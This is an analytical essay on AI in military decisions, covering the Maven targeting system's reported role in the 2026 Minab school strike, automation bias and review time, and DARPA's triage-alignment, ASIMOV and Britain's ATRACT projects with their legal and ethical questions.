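The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage, because its analysts had more video than they could watch. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, calls this early use the clearest example of automation reducing analysts' errors in a supporting role. The current version, the Maven Smart System, comes from the data company Palantir and gives staff access to language models, including Anthropic's Claude.

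US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven in the war that began on 28 February 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the software generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than twice the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book on the project that gives Maven's later pace as 5,000 targets in a single day.

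US officials described a smaller role for the language model, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report from March carried by the Oman Observer. In their account, Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both descriptions could be true of the same process. If officers start at the top of a ranked list, the ranking affects which sites they consider, even if an officer formally nominates every target.

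A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and 5,000 is one every 17 seconds. Each review could have taken longer, because many people can work at once and planners may have studied some of the sites years earlier. If 40 people each spent 12 hours reviewing, 1,000 targets would get almost 29 minutes each and 5,000 would get just under six. The published totals do not show how many people reviewed the targets, how senior they were or how long they took, so readers cannot tell from them whether the targets were reviewed carefully or hardly at all.

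Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide whether to strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. How much control the commanders had in practice depends on what they could check before deciding.

### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, reports at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded, though other counts are higher.

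The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but a wall separating the two was built between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. The Washington Post (2026) found satellite images showing separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. The school also had its own website. Public evidence of civilian use went back about a decade.

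The most formal published findings come from a UN fact-finding mission, which reported in September 2026 that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require. The investigators said that US forces had acted recklessly (Reuters, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, 2026). They also concluded that the forces aimed at the school building and did not hit it by accident while attacking the base (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). The forces could still have been mistaken about what the building was, because an officer can deliberately attack a school that is listed in the records as a barracks.

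Press accounts of the mission's report differ on which crime it identified. Anzalone quotes a finding of "launching an indiscriminate attack", while EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack". The mission also examined a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd, which may explain the difference.

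US military investigators reached a preliminary conclusion within two weeks. The New York Times reported on 11 March that they held the United States responsible and traced the strike to outdated targeting data. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that using such old intelligence showed the United States had failed to take all feasible precautions.

The final version has taken much longer. An independent investigation sent its findings to Central Command in April, and an official told CNN that the delay since then was due to a need to examine events further. In May the head of Central Command said that the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). The Pentagon had not published the final version by 23 October. Up to June, the US had officially said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes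 on the base, although an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit.

### Whether AI contributed

In a March letter, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target. At about the same time, officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame. They thought this unlikely and attributed the strike to human error of the kind that happens in wars.

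Bloomberg's later account gives the software a larger role. According to EconoTimes's summary, people involved in the internal review said that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

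These claims come from anonymous sources close to the review, so they deserve some weight. But they remain allegations about an unpublished document, and the Pentagon has released no evidence for or against them.

Bloomberg's account also conflicts less with the officials' account than it might seem. If Bloomberg's sources are right, people failed to update a record, the software passed on the old label, and other people trusted the result. That could be called human error, or an error in which AI played a part. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is probably true, but it wouldn't explain how the software influenced that person.

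No published investigation has settled what would have happened without Maven. Analysts compiling a list by hand from the same records could have included the same building. According to Bloomberg's sources, this would have taken them hours, where Maven took minutes. Somebody might have noticed the play area in that time, or nobody might have looked.

Another possible explanation is that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg reported their absence and linked it partly to staff cuts. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes the programme that such specialists had worked under. The programme, begun in 2022, called for detailed analysis before attacks, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, and also lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal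 force and widened the categories of target. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed. A specialist mapping the area around the base could have found the school whether or not Maven had recommended it.

The strike was not the kind of difficult decision that the In the Moment programme studies, because competent officers agree that they should not attack a working primary school. Setting the software to decide like the best officer in Central Command might have made no difference, because that officer might also have approved a target labelled "IRGC facility". In the terms of the blood reserve example, the difference in values, *d*, could have been zero even though the error about the facts was enormous.

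Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. It still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so an old label can remain there until a person changes it.

These changes deal with facts, but someone must still make a value judgement about how much doubt is enough to take a site off the list. Two commanders might agree that a building has a 2% chance of being a school, yet one might drop it while the other asks for another day of surveillance or goes ahead. Data can improve the 2% estimate but cannot determine the limit on acceptable doubt. A measured attribute could describe how each commander sets that limit, much as the transfer threshold did for the emergency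 physicians, though the law also restricts which limits a commander may choose.

### Automation bias and the time available for review

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as staff would have done if they had approved the school because Maven listed it. It can also lead people to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, which would have happened if staff had assumed that Maven would flag a school.

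Kane and Chaudhry describe the bias as well documented in research on people working with machines. They think language models make it worse because a fluent recommendation with exact coordinates looks as though someone has checked it. They also cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those figures are a weak guide to Maven, where the model can work from military records instead of memory. In the reported error at Minab, the software apparently repeated a false record accurately, so a check for facts invented by the model would not have caught it.

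Reviewers need both time and a second source to catch errors. Suppose one site in every hundred on a list has the wrong label, and a reviewer who looks at fresh satellite images catches nine out of ten of these errors. One in every thousand sites listed would then be wrong and get through. If the reviewer only rereads the label in the database that the software used, all the errors get through, however long the review takes. A medic has the same problem when checking an algorithm's advice against the faulty blood-pressure monitor that supplied its data.

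It is also hard to tell from outside whether a review has become a formality. If ten sites on a list of 1,000 are wrongly labelled, a careful reviewer who rejects nine of them approves 99.1% of the list, and someone who approves everything without looking approves 100%. The rates are close because most of the labels are correct. Central Command could learn more by adding some sites it knows to be wrong, before any order to strike, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with images of fake weapons.

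The evidence that this happens in military use is suggestive but limited. Bloomberg's sources allege overconfidence among some staff. The two triage experts who left patients to a program without reading its explanations did so in a small study, not in wartime. ARI argues that short decision times and automation bias turn supervision into "rubber-stamping", but also says it is still unclear whether analysts in the Iran war could properly assess Maven's recommendations. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their testimony is informed opinion, and the public record contains no measurement of how review quality changed with speed in the Iran war.

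ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for defensive systems that must react at once. Five seconds is enough to stop an obvious mistake, such as a weapon locked on to an ambulance with visible markings. It would not have helped at Minab, where the label was plausible and the evidence against it was in other sources. The rule would also apply only to weapons that can attack on their own, while Maven's recommendations already go to a person. For those recommendations, a rule specifying what the reviewer must check would be more useful than a minimum review time.

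Rapid adoption can also leave less time to test the software itself. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release, and on 1 May it increased the number of companies whose models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry object that the Pentagon did not expand its evaluation capacity to match. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four pillars, but did not make any office responsible for it or direct any money to it.

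Replacing the model behind a targeting tool could affect values as well as accuracy. If the models' priorities differ as much as those in the emergency triage tests, the change could alter which sites rank highest without anyone deciding to change the priorities. An operator who had learned how the old model behaved would have to learn how the new one does, possibly every few months.

### Target options within seconds

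In June 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reported on a further step, the use of agentic software to suggest targets. Agentic software carries out a series of tasks by itself, choosing each step based on the last, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers one request at a time. Tucker also noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. Providing options within seconds is an aim, and the announcement is not evidence of how well the tool works in the field.

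A tool like this would still be advisory if a commander had to choose from its list. It might suit decisions on which experts disagree, if the list covered the defensible options. But the commander sees only the options the software includes. If it offers three ways to strike a site and leaves out waiting for better images, it has already decided whether to strike now, which a cautious commander would consider first. A triage program that offered Harris two ways to treat the driver would have the same problem.

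When software produces options in seconds, the delay also moves to the person who has to choose. When a staff spent two hours preparing three options, someone could object to them during that time. With the new tool, objections have to come afterwards, from people who did not prepare the options and may not know what the software took into account. A commander could set aside time for this, but in a war the pressure is usually to move on to the next target.

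### The case for faster analysis

People make terrible targeting mistakes without AI. A tired analyst using an old map can cause a school to be destroyed, so the officials who blamed Minab on human error were also making an argument for the software. The proper comparison is between the errors a staff makes with the software and those the same staff makes without it.

ARI, which wants tighter rules, accepts that AI can sort through far more data than people can, gives commanders information sooner and reduces their mental burden. Software can compare every site on a list with recent images, which no human team could do overnight for a thousand sites. If the upgraded version of Maven had been in use in February, it might have flagged the conflict between the IRGC label and the school's website. The post-Minab changes were made in the hope that software will catch such conflicts, but nobody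 has published a test of the changes.

Faster analysis can also leave more time for judgement. Suppose a team has 12 hours before an operation and needs eight of them to prepare a list of 100 targets by hand. That leaves four hours for review. If software cuts the preparation to ten minutes, the team has almost 12 hours for review.

| Preparation | Targets on the list | Review time per target |
|---|---|---|
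| By hand, 8 hours | 100 | 2.4 minutes |
| By software, 10 minutes | 100 | 7.1 minutes |
| By software, 10 minutes | 1,000 | 43 seconds |

The software's defenders are right as long as the target list stays the same length. In this example, reviewers using the software can give each target more attention than before until the list reaches about 296 targets, and less after that. A commander therefore chooses, perhaps without realising it, whether to use the saved hours for checking or for more strikes. Central Command's pace on the first day suggests that it used at least some of them for more strikes, though it may also have added reviewers.

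A similar choice would arise with triage. Harris could use the time he saved by delegating to re-examine the driver, or his commanders could use it to give him twice as many casualties.

More strikes can also outweigh better accuracy. If one strike in 1,000 hits the wrong building, and software halves that rate but raises the number of strikes from 1,000 to 3,000, the expected number of wrong buildings hit rises from 1 to 1.5. The software's defenders and critics could then both be right, because each strike would be safer but more civilians would die.

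### Missing records and missing comparisons

Nobody outside the military can calculate such rates for the Iran campaign. The number of strikes is public, but the number of mistaken targets and the number of Maven's recommendations that staff rejected are not. One known disaster among 13,000 strikes does not give an error rate, because there may be other mistakes that investigators have not found or confirmed.

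Even complete records would not isolate Maven's effect, because there is no equivalent war without it for comparison. Central Command fought this war with new software, at a faster tempo, and after the government had closed the civilian-harm programme and loosened the rules on lethal force. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a poor comparison because the enemy, the weapons and the intelligence were all different. Analysts could have compared two headquarters with similar work if one had received the software some months before the other and both had recorded their mistakes in the same way.

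Some successes and failures are also more likely to be reported than others. The UN, journalists and satellite analysts investigated the deaths of more than a hundred children, but a mistaken missile strike that destroyed an empty warehouse might never be investigated. If Maven alerted an officer to a clinic in time to prevent a strike, the only record may be a line in a classified log. The military also has reasons to publicise successes and can withhold evidence of failures. Bloomberg reported in October that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold back the Minab findings until after the midterm elections.

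## Ethical and legal analysis: responsibility and the power to challenge a decision

In October 2026 the families of the children killed at Minab were still waiting for the Pentagon to explain how the school became a target. If an algorithm assigned the only supplies to the sergeant and the driver died, the driver's family would want an explanation too. They might ask whether there was a lawful reason to prefer the sergeant, and who would be held responsible if there was not.

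### What the law already settles

The law of war forbids some reasons for treating one casualty before another, whatever experts think of them. The main rule is Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, the 1949 treaty that protects wounded and sick soldiers. Under its third paragraph, quoted by the Centre for Military Ethics, "only urgent medical reasons" can justify priority in the order of treatment. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the Geneva Conventions, explains that nationality is not such a reason.

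Article 10 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that also covers civilians, forbids distinguishing among the wounded on any grounds except medical ones. Britain has ratified the Protocol and the United States has not. But Article 12 binds both countries, and the ICRC lists the Protocol's rule as customary law, which binds states even if they have not signed a treaty.

Affiliation focus, the tendency to favour one's own unit, fails this test. A medic who treats the sergeant because they belong to the same unit has no medical reason, even though the driver is on the same side. A medical reason can happen to favour the unit. For instance, the medic might already know the sergeant's blood group and be able to start a transfusion sooner. The reason is then that the blood group is known, and the driver would get the same advantage if his were printed on his identity tag.

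Merit focus fails too. An enemy who planted the mine and was close enough to be wounded by it has the same claim to treatment as the people in the vehicle. (The Conventions apply in armed conflict, so they would not cover a thief hurt in a peacetime robbery, but civilian medical ethics generally reaches the same result.)

Harris and Novak have better arguments, because predictions of survival and recovery are both medical. More than one order of treatment can also count as medical. For example, the Centre for Military Ethics says that medics in mass-casualty incidents choose casualties who can benefit from simple treatment, while in what it calls major incidents they treat the most severe cases first.

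The word "urgent" makes Novak's choice harder to defend, though. Both men need the supplies urgently, and Novak prefers the sergeant because he is more likely to recover fully. A lawyer could argue that this is a judgement about the value of life with a disability, not an urgent medical reason. Harris's choice is easier to defend, but the wording does not clearly rule out either choice.

Novak and the medic who favours the unit both treat the sergeant, but only that medic clearly breaks the rule. An investigator therefore cannot tell from the choice alone whether it was lawful.

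### Attributes that an algorithm may not copy

Researchers can reply that they can measure a tendency without endorsing it. A hospital that wants to stop favouritism needs to know how common it is. Because people disagree strongly about merit and affiliation, these attributes are also useful for testing whether a match in attributes affects trust. These are good reasons to do the research. In *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the British government calls ITM a fundamental research programme.

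The reply no longer works once somebody wants to deploy the algorithm. In its 2022 call for bids, DARPA envisaged service members answering probes in the field to fine-tune an algorithm, as the final step in accepting it for use. If those probes measured affiliation, a medic would give the algorithm an unlawful preference just before switching it on. An army that had recorded that preference as a number, approved it and applied it to every casualty could not plead stress, as a medic who favoured a friend while under fire might.

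This also affects the results on trust. Merit and affiliation were two of the four attributes in the American study of military medics, and the 85% figure came from targets that combined several attributes. That figure therefore probably depends in part on preferences that no fielded algorithm could lawfully apply. Repeating the study with only lawful attributes would better show whether medics would prefer an algorithm they could actually be given.

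One solution is to put legal limits outside the part of the program that adapts to a person. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* (Lee, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) recommends "ethical hard stops" for matters such as the Geneva Conventions, with more flexible rules inside them. In Kitware's regression method, this would mean leaving affiliation out of the calculation, because setting its target to zero would still include it.

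Even that might not be enough, since a language model might rate a casualty's injuries differently after reading that he is "a sergeant from your unit". An evaluator could run a thousand pairs of cases that differ only in the casualties' units. If the choice changed with the units more often than it changed when the same case was repeated, the algorithm would not be deciding on medical grounds alone. DARPA designed ITM for decisions that have no answer key, like the choice between Harris and Novak, but this test has a right answer because the law settles whether merit and affiliation may affect the decision.

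### Whose values count

Someone has to choose whose priorities the algorithm follows. Ditz (2022), in *Military Wants AI Decision-Makers To Replace Humans*, predicted that military AI would echo the views of the highest-ranking officials and questioned how trustworthy the "highly trusted humans" would be.

DARPA's plans give this objection some weight. It expected the evaluators to supply perhaps three to five trusted decision-makers for its tests. In its example of small field units, a carefully chosen group of experts would set the standard for algorithms across the whole force, so a few people's priorities could affect thousands of casualties. Turek told the medical magazine Proto (2022) that integrity and perceived benevolence are essential when people judge whom to trust. Those are sensible qualities to look for, but Harris and Novak could both have them.

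Medics should have a say in the decision because they must carry it out and live with it afterwards. That is a good reason to let Harris object, but it doesn't give him special authority over the driver's life.

A commander has authority and knows things about the operation that a distant committee does not. In DARPA's announcement, Turek argued that fixed risk values would not work because combat and a commander's intent both change quickly. His argument is persuasive for the blood reserve, since a commander who expects another attack should hold more blood back. It is a poor argument for changing who is entitled to treatment, because Article 12 applies in the same way before and after an attack.

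The casualties have the most to lose, but their wishes may conflict. The army could not settle such conflicts by having soldiers agree in advance that their commander's unit comes first, because under Article 7 of the *Geneva Convention (I) for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded*, the wounded cannot give up the rights the Convention secures to them.

The public, including soldiers who may one day be casualties, can take part before anyone is hurt. In *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, Verdiesen and Dignum (2022) tried a method that could help them do so. Specialists from the military, government, research, industry and a campaigning organisation were given a scenario in which an armed drone protects soldiers clearing bombs from a road. They ranked the drone's possible actions, from warning the soldiers to attacking without permission, discussed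 the values at stake in each, and then ranked them again.

Verdiesen and Dignum found that discussion changed which options people considered acceptable. The study had only 12 usable responses and no control group that ranked the options twice without discussion, so some of the change may have been noise. If the finding holds, it is a problem for ITM, because DARPA wanted its trusted experts to answer independently of one another. An algorithm that copied their answers might follow priorities that the experts would abandon after an hour's discussion.

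It would make sense to divide the authority between a public process, which would set limits on the weight of full recovery relative to survival, and the commander, who would choose a weight within them. If the limits were 0 and 0.6, for example, a commander could choose 0.5 and treat the sergeant, or 0.2 and treat the driver, but could not choose Novak's own weight, which is above 0.6.

### Other objections from 2022 and DARPA's replies

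Much of the early criticism responded to press reports, which described the programme in a slightly misleading way. *The military wants AI to replace human decision-making in battle* (Verma, 2022) introduced it to Washington Post readers with the bombing of Kabul airport in August 2021, which killed 183 people. In the Italian newspaper La Repubblica, Signorelli (2022) quoted the Post as saying that the aim was to remove human prejudices and so save more lives. But the programme copies human tendencies, so an algorithm set to match a medic would keep whatever prejudices the researchers had measured, even if it might avoid the effects of panic or exhaustion.

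Signorelli also asked whether software without common sense could cope with unforeseen situations, and whether the military would later use it to position troops or choose whom to attack. Ditz had the same suspicion. They had reason to expect the method to spread to other military uses. DARPA's announcement began with commanders who make different tactical decisions on the battlefield, its call for bids favoured theories that would apply in other important military domains, and the second phase added cyber defence. None of this shows that DARPA planned to use ITM for targeting.

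Sara Gerke, a law professor who studies AI in health care, made more specific objections in Proto. She said when one person might have to die so that another can live, the model should be interpretable, meaning people can understand how it reached its answer. She also warned that people in emergencies are especially likely to follow whatever a machine recommends, and asked whether medics would have to obey the tool when they disagreed with it.

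Turek acknowledged that the project was full of "cross-disciplinary challenges". He hoped to involve civilians as well as the Department of Defense, and said that the research teams could publish without restriction. DARPA also wanted the programme's experts in ethics, law and policy to advise throughout the research. They were to examine the moral and legal effects of design choices while developers were still making them, a process DARPA called DevEthOps. They were also to hold two outreach events in each phase.

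Involving these experts from the start is better than asking for their approval at the end, when changes are expensive. But the call for bids also asked the same team to recommend how military policy could change to "best leverage ITM technologies". A team that helps to get a technology adopted is badly placed to say that nobody should use it. An outside body with the power to refuse certification would be a stronger safeguard. The advisers also could not answer Gerke's question about obedience by themselves, because the answer depends on the orders the army gives its medics.

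### How someone could challenge a decision

A decision is contestable if the people who use it or are affected by it can find out the reasons for it, challenge it and have it changed. Suppose the hospital commander thinks like Novak, and the algorithm copies the commander and gives the supplies to the sergeant. Several people could have reason to object.

| Who objects | When | Possible ground | Who could act |
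|---|---|---|---|
| Units that the hospital serves | Before anyone uses the algorithm | The profile gives too much weight to full recovery | The commander or a certifying body |
| Harris | Before the sergeant gets the supplies | The driver's figures are wrong | Harris, if he may override the algorithm |
| The driver's family | After his death | The algorithm relied on a false fact or an unlawful reason | Military investigators, or a court with jurisdiction |
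| An auditor | After many decisions | The errors fall mainly on one group | Whoever can suspend the algorithm |

Verdiesen and Dignum describe a similar cycle of oversight for autonomous weapons. Before deployment, people turn abstract values into requirements that someone can check. During deployment, they monitor the system's inputs and outputs. Afterwards, a forum with the authority to hold people to account reviews what happened, and its findings change the requirements for the next deployment. For the hospital, "no favouritism" could become the requirement that swapping the casualties' units does not change the choice.

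The family's chances of successfully challenging the decision depend on the record. It would need to contain each man's figures and their source, the commander's profile and who approved it, the ratings of each option, the software version, and any attempt to override the software. Investigators could use this record to run the decision again.

Suppose they discover that the algorithm put the driver's chance of full recovery, if he survived, at 20% when a scan implied 40%. Call the correct chance *q*. The expected full recoveries are:

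- Treat the driver: (0.1 × 0.9) + 0.8*q* = 0.09 + 0.8*q*
- Treat the sergeant: (0.5 × 0.9) + 0.3*q* = 0.45 + 0.3*q*

These are equal when *q* is 72%. The family would be right that the algorithm had used a false figure, but at 40% it would still have selected the sergeant for treatment. If the scan had implied 80%, the error would have deprived the driver of treatment. Rerunning the algorithm with the men's units swapped could show whether it had also used an unlawful reason.

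The family may accept all the figures and still agree with Harris. No investigator could then call the decision a mistake, because the algorithm did what the commander wanted and the law probably allowed it. The family could still complain to whoever sets the limits on profiles, which might change how the next two casualties fare but would come too late for the driver. DARPA observed that insurance can soften the effects when a self-driving car's choices differ from its owner's wishes, and that difficult military decisions have no equivalent. Since nobody can return the supplies, most of the protection has to be in place before the algorithm is used.

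Some problems do not show up in any single case. In *War and Technology*, the military ethicist French argues that the kind of error matters as well as the number. An algorithm that makes fewer mistakes than medics would still be unethical, in French's view, if it consistently underestimated how likely one sex or race was to survive. Suppose that medics misjudge ten of 100 casualties, including two of the 20 women, while an algorithm misjudges only six, all of them women. The algorithm is better overall, but its error rate for women is 30%, compared with the medics' 10%. Each of the six women's families would see a single wrong estimate, so only someone with access to all the records could find the pattern.

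### Copies, protocols and lists of options

When an algorithm copies the commander, its reasons are hard to challenge. The family can only dispute whether the commander would have made the same decision. They can ask the commander, which most software doesn't allow, but the commander may have had second thoughts since the driver died. They could also argue that a profile based on six answers misrepresents the commander. Publishing the profile in advance would make objections easier, although commanders who knew it would be published might give the answers they wanted people to see.

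A published protocol is easier to challenge. The driver's unit could object to it before deployment, and his family could check afterwards whether the program had followed it. But people who object to the rule itself may have to wait years for a revision.

If the program lists the defensible options, Harris can object before he uses the supplies. The record will show which options he rejected and, if he had time to add them, his reasons. The family could also complain that the list left out an option, such as asking the helicopter to bring more blood. These safeguards don't help if the algorithm decides alone.

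Case-based systems allow another kind of argument. Researchers at Drexel University compare their method to citing legal precedent. If the algorithm relied on an earlier case in which a driver had done badly, the family's representative could point out that the earlier driver had a head injury and this one did not.

Whatever the system shows him, Harris's right to object means little if using it endangers his career. He has to explain himself if he overrides the algorithm and the sergeant dies, but if he follows it and the driver dies, he can say that he followed it. French asks what "healthy dissent" would look like once AI has a role in such decisions. Part of the answer is for investigators to review a sample of the cases where medics agreed with the algorithm as well as those where they overrode it, because otherwise agreeing will always be the safer choice for the medic.

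### Who answers for the algorithm's choice

If the algorithm decides alone, it may be unclear who should answer for the driver's death. Harris did not choose, the commander never saw the case, and the developers could not have predicted it. Nobody can usefully punish the program. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, because nobody seems responsible for a choice that a person would normally answer for. In *The New Republic*'s reporting on military AI, the philosopher Jeremy Davis gives a more immediate version of the worry, which is that soldiers might explain a killing by saying that "the computer told me to".

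A natural reply is that whoever set or chose the profile remains answerable, as DARPA expected of the commander in its hospital example. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at a US Army staff school, conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026) that nobody can delegate responsibility to a machine. In their example, someone who designs an AI to choose which track a runaway trolley takes is still morally responsible for the people the trolley hits.

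The reply works well when the algorithm does what the commander intended. Alignment may even narrow the responsibility gap, because commanders can predict the choices of an algorithm that closely copies their judgment better than those of a baseline algorithm. When something else goes wrong, responsibility is more scattered.

| Why the driver did not get the supplies | Who has most to answer for |
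|---|---|
| The algorithm correctly applied the commander's priorities | The commander |
| The profile misrepresented those priorities | Those who measured and approved it |
| The program misread the driver's injuries | The developers and evaluators, and the commander if tests had revealed the fault |
| A software update changed the choice | Whoever approved the update |

Being answerable is also different from being to blame. The commander can owe the family an explanation and a promise to fix the problem without having done anything wrong. But it is fair to hold commanders responsible only if they have enough control over the algorithm. A commander who could not inspect it, test it or switch it off would be little more than a scapegoat.

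Responsibility is harder to assign in DARPA's small-unit example. The novice who switches on the algorithm cannot judge its priorities, and the experts whose answers it copies may never have agreed to decide for that unit. Unless an officer accepts responsibility for the algorithm before the unit leaves, no one is clearly responsible for its decisions.

Drawing on work by Sara Gaines, French doubts that leaving the choice to an algorithm would protect medics from moral injury, the damage to people's confidence that they and others will act justly. Survivors often feel guilty even when they had no alternative. Harris could still wonder whether he should have overridden the program or, if it allowed no override, why he had turned it on.

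### Whether delegation erodes moral skill

Ringquist and Thompson think that AI could harm military judgement even when its recommendations are good. They start from Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and choose well. People acquire it by practice, as they acquire courage by doing brave things. Officers who repeatedly accept a machine's answer are practising deference, and may gradually lose the ability to decide for themselves. Ringquist and Thompson do not oppose using AI, and point out that someone who routinely ignored a useful tool would also lack good judgement.

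French gives an example of the kind of judgement an army would not want to lose. In Somalia in 1992, the American colonel Michael Campbell had orders to destroy three enemy tanks. When their turrets turned towards the Americans, his subordinates urged him to fire, but something made him hesitate. Children then climbed out of the hatches. The crews had abandoned the tanks during the night, and the children had been playing in them. French asks how much harder it would have been to hold fire if an AI had also identified the tanks as urgent targets. Hesitation can save lives, but it might have got the colonel's soldiers killed if enemy crews had still been in the tanks.

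French also cites a study in which senior doctors tended to trust their own judgement over an AI's advice, while less experienced doctors tended to defer to it. If medics behave the same way, the less experienced ones would get the least practice at making decisions, even though they need it most.

This is a particular problem for ITM, which depends on experts worth copying. Today's trusted medics developed their judgement by making difficult decisions and seeing others disagree with them. If the next generation delegates those decisions, there may be nobody suitable to copy in twenty years, and the algorithms would keep applying the priorities of people who had retired. An algorithm matched to Harris might also give him fewer reasons to question himself than working beside Novak would.

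Researchers could measure how fast medics would lose these skills by following two groups for a year, one that delegates and one that does not, then giving both the same new cases without an algorithm. The test should check whether medics notice the considerations that matter, since Harris and Novak can reach different answers with equal skill. If the delegating group did worse, the army could require medics to keep making decisions themselves in exercises. In a real emergency with thirty casualties, a medic may be too busy to learn much from each decision anyway.

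### ASIMOV and ATRACT

Two other defence projects approach these problems differently. DARPA (2024) describes its ASIMOV programme as an attempt to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. The programme does not try to match a machine to a person. It focuses on autonomous weapons but does not build them or design their algorithms. Its researchers are developing software that generates many variations of a scenario, with increasing ethical difficulty.

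In *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, Keller compares the intended benchmarks to technology readiness levels, a widely used scale from the 1970s for how mature a technology is. The US military's principles, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, are a starting point, but it is unclear whether they can be turned into numbers. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

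It seems possible to measure difficulty. If ten experts split evenly on one case and nine to one on another, the first is harder in at least one sense. Readiness is harder to measure, because scoring the choice between the sergeant and the driver would require an answer key. A benchmark could still test whether a system ignored the men's units, ruled out treating the broken finger and identified the remaining choice as hard.

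Critics have asked whose ethics ASIMOV will measure. DARPA's *ASIMOV* page defines "military operational values" as the principles that guide military personnel, and makes following the commander's intent a key part of the work. A system could therefore score well by the military's standards but badly by those of the people it affects. Six of the seven contractors are companies, including the arms manufacturers Lockheed Martin and RTX. The seventh is the University of New South Wales, which is partnered with Arizona State University, according to the latter's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025).

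A philosopher from a rejected team told The New Republic that paying Raytheon, now RTX, to work out the ethics of AI weapons was like a headline from a satirical newspaper. Peter Asaro, who campaigns for control of such weapons, replied that contractors already decide those terms. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, defended the research, saying it would be useful to find out whether a computer can capture ethics. That is a fair reason to fund the work, but companies that might sell the weapons should not have the final say on the benchmark. RTX and Kitware also have roles in ITM, so the two programmes are not fully independent checks on each other.

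Britain's ATRACT project is closer to triage. Lee and colleagues are designing a drone that finds wounded soldiers with thermal and visual cameras, uses their vital signs to estimate how badly they are hurt, and sends this information to a medic and a command post. It is meant to speed up triage and reduce the time medics are exposed to attack. The medic decides whom to treat, and ATRACT rules out delegating that decision. Britain also supports research on when medics would delegate such decisions, through its defence scientists' trials of ITM's methods.

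The project applies five principles from the Ministry of Defence: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The team turned these into a two-part checklist, with a short quantitative check of basic compliance and a longer questionnaire in which developers must explain their reasoning. The checklist requires the system to keep traceable records of its data and of how it reached its recommendations, which is much of what the driver's family would need. To reduce bias, the team collected training images of men and women of different ages and skin tones.

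Leaving the decision with the medic makes it much clearer who is responsible, but the drone's design still involves value judgements. If the drone reports the sergeant first, or displays severity more prominently than the chance of survival, it may influence whom Harris treats. Lee and colleagues recognise the risk that medics will rely on the drone too much or too little. They also warn that someone could send it false orders in a faked voice, or use it for surveillance or targeting, in which case it could lose the legal protection that medical equipment has in war.

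ATRACT had not reached testing when Lee and colleagues published their framework in February 2026, so it provides no evidence yet that medics would make better decisions with such a drone. This version will not go into service. Lee and colleagues expect later versions to be more autonomous, perhaps fully so, and leave the ethics of those versions to future work.
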